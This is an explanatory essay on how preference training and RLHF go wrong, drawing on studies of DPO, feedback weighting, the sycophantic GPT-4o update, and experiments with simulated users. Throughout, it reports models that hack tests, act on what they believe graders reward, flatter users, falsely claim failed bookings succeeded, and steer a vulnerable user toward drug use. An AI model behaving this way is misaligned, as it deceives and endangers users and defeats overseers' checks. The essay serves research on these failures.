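Training directly on comparisons can even make the preferred answer rarer. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer A relative to the rejected answer B. Let π be the policy and π₀ the starting model. Training tries to increase

[ln π(A) − ln π₀(A)] − [ln π(B) − ln π₀(B)]

Suppose A, the preferred answer, starts with a probability of 20% and B with 10%. After training, A has 10% and B has 1%. The first bracket is ln 0.5, or −0.69, and the second is ln 0.1, or −2.30, so the difference between them has risen from 0 to 1.61. By this measure training has succeeded, although the policy now gives the preferred answer half as often. The other 19 percentage points have gone to answers that nobody compared.

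In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Razin, Malladi and colleagues show that these other answers can mean the opposite of the preferred one. Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can sharply raise the probability of "Yes". In a more serious case, they used preferences between responses to unsafe requests to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They trace the effect to pairs of answers that the model represents similarly, so that lowering the probability of one also lowers the probability of the other.

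The preferences in these examples were right, so this is another signal fault. It is also a coverage problem, because the training objective doesn't constrain where the lost probability goes. A separate reward model would at least score the answers that became more common, though it might score them wrongly.

### Learning to hack from honest answers

The faults so far come from wrong scores or badly directed updates. A policy can also learn an unwanted habit when every output it trains on is acceptable. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, a 2025 post, Azarbal and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with several test cases, one of which was wrong. A correct program fails the wrong test, so the model can pass it only by writing a special exception for that case. The researchers counted such exceptions as hacks.

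Researchers told a model to pass the tests even if this required special exceptions, and it hacked 28% of the time. They then trained the model on only the honest solutions, leaving out the instruction that had encouraged hacking. On new problems of the same kind, the model hacked significantly more often than before. When the researchers kept the instruction in the training data, hacking fell.

The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the honest programs. The model mentioned the tests in half of its reasoning texts, stated an intention to pass them in 32% and identified a wrong test in 20%. In one problem, the wrong test expected 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model considered adding an exception for this test, then wrote a correct program. Training on this example reinforces both writing the honest program and considering a hack.

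The experiment has several limitations. The dataset had only 146 examples, and a language model did most of the filtering, though the researchers checked many examples by hand and removed two or three hacks that the filter had missed. They had also seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, where they could identify hacks without a judge. But they did not train a model on the programs without the reasoning, which would have tested their explanation more directly.

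The same data increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked often to begin with. In every model, leaving out the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it. A model that already reasons about hacking may learn less from the reasoning in the data than from the honest result.

Azarbal and colleagues say that changing the instructions in this way is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. Their experiment shows only that correct labels on final answers don't guarantee that hacking will decline. Azarbal has since described the reverse procedure as a remedy, in which the developer generates answers under instructions that discourage misbehaviour, then trains the model on them under more permissive instructions.

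Unwanted traits can spread in ordinary reinforcement learning too. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In the equation's simplest form, a trait becomes more common if it is positively correlated with success, whether or not it causes that success. The paper describes a toy policy whose reward depended only on the quality of its actions. Some actions also had an irrelevant trait, which spread when it was positively correlated with quality and declined when the correlation was negative. The trait could not spread if no action had it, so training can amplify only traits that the policy's actions already have.

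### Models that side with the grader

An interest in the grader itself is one trait that could accompany high rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model thinks about its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A model can write good code because users need it or because the grader rewards it. Both motives produce the same behaviour and earn the same reward as long as the grader rewards what users need.

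To separate them, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs by training each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, OpenAI's grader rewarded finishing a task by any means, while the company's leadership valued honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

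The contrast is necessary because a model might assume that people want whatever the grader rewards. If the documents had described only the grader, the model could have changed its behaviour to help users or developers.

The researchers applied the method to stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

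| Stage of training | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model was far more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. The invented documents showed that it would keep its promise if it thought the grader rewarded that. They did not make it dishonest, because without them it already broke the promise at about the 87% rate in the table.

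The trend was similar for harmless choices of coding style. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the model at later stages followed the grader's supposed preferences more when they conflicted with those of users or leadership, or with an invented European law. Its choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so it hadn't simply become more responsive to all the documents.

Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models they had trained to please a known authority, and it identified the correct authority. They then tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests. Its answers shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. Training that rewards cheating may therefore make a model more responsive to graders' preferences in general.

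These figures describe behaviour on programming tasks, mostly in one family of models, and the researchers can't rule out that some difference between the documents favoured the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), an independent blog post from December, applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and did not find the increase. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a model more reward-seeking, but it doesn't always do so.

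Better raters would not necessarily solve this problem. Even if every score is correct, a model whose goal is to help and one whose goal is a high score can earn the same reward, so the reward does not steer training towards the first. More varied test cases help only if the reward-seeking model mispredicts what the grader will reward.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Varied training might even make the problem worse. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research and others, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework that divides the change in how common a trait is into separate training pressures. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

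Suppose a developer can run 10,000 training updates, split evenly across environments. A skill that is useful in only one environment gets 1,000 updates if there are ten environments, but only ten if there are 1,000. A habit of working out what the grader wants could be useful in every environment, so it might benefit from all 10,000 updates in both cases. Adding environments therefore weakens the advantage of the narrow skill without weakening the general habit.

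*Physics of RL*, an earlier post, reaches a similar result with a toy model. Even when reward-seeking is very rare at the start, enough variety in the training environments makes it dominant by the end. The post calls this a hypothesis. One reader observes that the result depends on how well reward-seeking transfers between environments compared with how quickly the model learns local skills. Another comment adds that arithmetic also transfers well and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Variety could therefore favour honest general skills just as much.

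Van der Weij and colleagues have tested their framework on several training methods and models. Those tests support it as a description of how traits spread, but they don't show that varied training produces reward-seeking in a leading model. The o3 results don't show this either, because they compare earlier and later stages of one run, not runs with more and less variety. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, reward-seeking is only one of several motives that would score well in training, and it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

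## Where signal faults and rater faults act together

Most of the experiments described so far changed one part of training at a time, but commercial developers often change several at once, which makes the cause of a failure harder to find. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released it in late April 2025 and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions.

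### The GPT-4o update

*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI's first account of the problem, attributes it to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the model's memory, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

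On this account, the users liked agreement, and the designers added the thumbs-based reward and set its weight. If the users had approved only of good advice, the new reward would not have favoured flattery. But the weight matters too. Suppose the primary reward puts a candid reply 1 point ahead of a flattering one, and the thumbs-based reward puts the flattering reply 3 points ahead. If the thumbs-based reward has 0.2 times the weight of the primary one, the candid reply wins by 0.4. If it has 0.5 times the weight, the flattering reply wins by 0.5. The users are the same in both cases, so this would be a joint fault.

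OpenAI's checks before release then missed the problem. None of the tests that decided a launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives different versions of a model to different users, people liked the update. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. In a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected. The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because both relied on what users liked. Casper and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of RLHF, since training and testing tend to fail together when both use human approval.

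The public record doesn't show how much each change contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published neither the weights nor results for versions with only one of the changes. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked, but this doesn't show how much the other changes mattered. The version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, so the April changes can't be the whole explanation. It's also unclear whether users made a mistake, since a thumbs-up may have meant only "I enjoyed this".

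For GPT-5, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives a sycophancy score of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early tests with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. Some users complained that the new model was colder, so their tastes had probably not changed much. This suggests that changing the signal can reduce sycophancy even if the users stay the same, but the two models differed in many other ways.

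### Changing only the weight

Meta ran the kind of controlled comparison that the GPT-4o record lacks. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would react to a chatbot's reply with a heart emoji. They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight their training gave this prediction, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

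| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often gave a heart as they ended a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. At the highest weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly, even to a user typing gibberish. The fault was in the signal, which counted each heart as evidence that saying goodbye had been a good reply. Users did nothing wrong by answering a farewell with a heart.

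Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply also scores well for helpfulness. They didn't measure sycophancy, and their helpfulness scores came from another reward model. Their results show that the weight on user approval can cause harm by itself, but not that it caused GPT-4o's sycophancy.

### How optimisation amplifies a rater's bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, point out that earlier evidence was mostly observational and didn't separate the effects of the learned reward from those of the optimisation that follows. They analyse an idealised form of RLHF in which training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(s × reward), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The strength of optimisation, s, equals 1/β, where β is the weight on the KL penalty.

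Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and biased ratings have led the reward model to score agreement 1 point above correction. Training raises the rate of agreement to 40% at optimisation strength s = 1 and to 65% at s = 2. If the reward model scored both answers equally, the rate would stay at 20% at any strength. In this example, stronger optimisation enlarges a change whose direction is set by the raters' bias.

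The strength of optimisation can also determine whether agreement rises or falls. Suppose every correction scores 1, while a tenth of the agreeing answers score 5 and the rest score 0. Corrections then average 1 and agreeing answers average 0.5. With s = 0.2, agreement falls slightly, to 19%. With s = 1, it rises to 59%, because strong optimisation favours the few answers with very high scores. A developer who tested only weak optimisation would conclude that the ratings were safe.

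### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when only some users are easy to influence. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct in four settings: therapy-like conversations, booking tickets, advice on risky choices, and political questions. Other language models played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on both, and repeated the process.

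Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking setting, the tool always failed, but users couldn't see this. They gave low ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim the booking had succeeded.

In the therapy setting, the researchers made some users easy to influence and described each user's character in notes that the model could read. Even when only 2% of users were easy to influence, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while treating everyone else appropriately. When 10% of the users in training were easy to influence, the model told a gullible man recovering from methamphetamine addiction to take a small hit, but urged an otherwise identical man who was open to other ways of coping not to take one.

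The researchers tried two safeguards. The first was to mix in standard safety data, up to three-quarters of the training data. This did little to reduce the harm but improved scores on safety benchmarks, so the model looked safer than it was. The second was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking instead. GPT-4o-mini had access to the failed bookings, and its instructions listed hiding an error as an example of deception, yet it let many of these conversations through.

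These experiments used small models and artificial users, and some of the settings were deliberately unrealistic. They show that a model can learn during training to find and exploit a small group of raters, but not how often this happens in real products.

### Different raters or later ratings

Including fewer easily influenced users would not have prevented the problem, since 2% was enough to cause it. The researchers' method of selecting conversations may also have increased this group's influence. If they had ranked all users' conversations together, and every conversation from the 2% had reached the top sixteenth, the group would have supplied 32% of the positive examples. Training on a random sample of ratings would have kept its share near 2%.

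Hiding the user's character from the model might have helped more. In a follow-up, half the users were easily influenced, but both kinds opened the conversation identically, so the model had to infer each user's type during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with easily influenced users and 20% of those with others. If it couldn't tell them apart at all, a harmful reply would have to raise its average score across all users to be reinforced. If such a reply gained 1 point with easily influenced users and lost 1 with everyone else, and only 2% of users were easily influenced, it would lose 0.96 points on average. Williams and colleagues note that paid annotators are harder to target because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate it.

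A later rating would probably have exposed the false bookings, since the user would eventually find that there was no ticket. But in the risky-choice setting, the simulated users rated some replies after acting on the advice. The researchers had made the risky choice turn out well at first, so these later ratings rewarded the model for encouraging it.

The GPT-4o case is similar. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users of the flattering version were more likely to return each day, so a delayed measure based on return visits would also have favoured it. OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but that will help only if the measure detects the harm. Someone who still believes the flattery a month later may still rate the model highly.

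### Can a rating be separated from its format?

The strongest objection to separating signal faults from rater faults is that a rating doesn't exist until someone asks for it. A developer who chooses the format also chooses the question raters answer, and so which errors they can make. Casper and colleagues give several examples. The order in which people see the answers can bias their scores, a fixed set of labels is misleading if none of them fits, and the value of a correction depends on the rater's skill. The developer also sets the working conditions, which may change how a rater labels.

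On this view, the user had no opinion about the quality of a farewell message until they saw a button for reacting to it, so there was no true rating for the heart emoji to distort. What a perfect rater would have done depends on what the button was supposed to mean.

An experiment can measure the effect of a change to the approval signal without a format-free rating for comparison. Similarly, a gardener can measure how much taller a plant variety grows with fertiliser, even though nobody can say what share of a plant's height comes from the seed and what share from the soil. Han and colleagues didn't need to know what a heart meant to show that giving it more weight made the chatbot say goodbye more often.

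Comparing two formats for collecting approval can show that changing the format made a difference, but only for the raters and model tested. It doesn't show how much of the original failure came from the raters and how much from the designer. If the new format also changes the question, people's judgements may change because of the question as well as the format. Someone also has to judge the results by a standard that doesn't depend on either format. If people disagree about that standard, the experiment can show what changed but not whether it was an improvement.

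### A two-by-two experiment

A developer can test for joint effects by varying the rater and the signal separately. For the health assistant, the ordinary raters could be members of the public and the improved raters pharmacists. The ordinary signal could be a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the improved signal a score with a large deduction for dangerous advice. The developer would train several copies of the same model on each of the four combinations, with the same questions, number of ratings and amount of training. Doctors who had not rated any training answers, and who did not know how each model was trained, would then count how often each one endorsed a user's mistaken belief.

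The table shows four possible patterns. All the figures are invented.

| Pattern | Neither improved | Better rater only | Better signal only | Both improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 38% | 12% | 10% |
| B | 40% | 12% | 38% | 10% |
| C | 40% | 15% | 20% | 10% |
| D | 40% | 38% | 38% | 10% |

The main effect of the rater is the average reduction in error from using a better rater, taken over both signals. In pattern C, a better rater removes 25 percentage points of error with the ordinary signal (40 − 15) and 10 with the improved one (20 − 10), so the main effect is 17.5. The improved signal removes 20 points with the worse rater and 5 with the better one, so its main effect is 12.5. The interaction is the difference between the rater's two effects, 25 − 10 = 15. It is positive because the two improvements remove some of the same error.

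A signal fault would produce pattern A, a rater fault pattern B and a joint fault pattern C. In pattern D, either weakness alone is enough to cause most of the failure, so each improvement removes only 2 points by itself. Both main effects are 15 points, which might suggest that either improvement would help much more than that, and the interaction is 2 − 28, or −26. The developer therefore has to look at all four results as well as the averages.

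The interaction also depends on how the developer measures improvement. If the error rate were 40% with neither improvement, 20% with either one alone and 10% with both, the interaction would be 10 percentage points, yet each improvement would halve the error rate whether or not the other was present. Estimating an interaction as precisely as a main effect also takes four times as many runs, if the results vary equally from run to run in all four combinations.

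Neither of the closest real experiments covers all four combinations. Han and colleagues changed the signal but not the users, while Mahmoud and colleagues compared a weak and a strong judge using the same rubrics.

### When a better rater doesn't help

A better rater may not help if the signal discards what the rater knows. If a pharmacist can give only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the developer has paid for expertise that is mostly lost in training.

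A better rater can also hide a fault in the signal. In pattern C, a developer who tested both signals only with pharmacists would see error rates of 15% and 10%, and might decide that the improved signal wasn't worth the cost. If the developer later replaced the pharmacists with ordinary users to save money, the error rate would rise to 40%. Something similar may have happened with GPT-4o, if the primary reward compensated for weaknesses in user feedback until the update reduced the primary reward's influence.

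### Replacing people with AI raters

An AI rater doesn't get tired, costs less than a human and can check facts during every rating. For GPT-5, OpenAI used an AI grader with web access to look for factual errors. Human reviewers agreed with its verdicts on claims 75% of the time. When OpenAI examined the disagreements, the grader tended to have identified more real errors than the people had. An AI model may already be the better rater for finding factual errors.

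Using an AI rater doesn't fix a badly built signal, however. If training adds up scores that should not be added, or gives approval too much weight, it will do the same with more accurate scores. The rating format also affects AI raters. Williams and colleagues found that language models were very bad at giving only occasional thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, as real users do, so they asked the models for scores from 1 to 10 and kept only the extremes.

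AI raters can also be fooled. The simulated users who rewarded false bookings were language models, and so was the judge that missed the subtler manipulation. If one model rates every answer, a policy that finds a single weakness can exploit it everywhere, whereas a varied group of people may not all share that weakness. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* raises the related question of what happens when a learned substitute for a human overseer departs from the judgement it is supposed to reproduce. A more capable substitute doesn't necessarily solve this because, like a stronger forecaster, it can approve an exploit the overseer doesn't understand.

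AI raters make the two-by-two experiment much cheaper. Researchers can give one model a known bias, have it rate the same answers in both formats, and repeat the training many times. The results would show how that bias interacts with each signal. They would still need to repeat at least part of the experiment with people to find out whether people's errors behave the same way.
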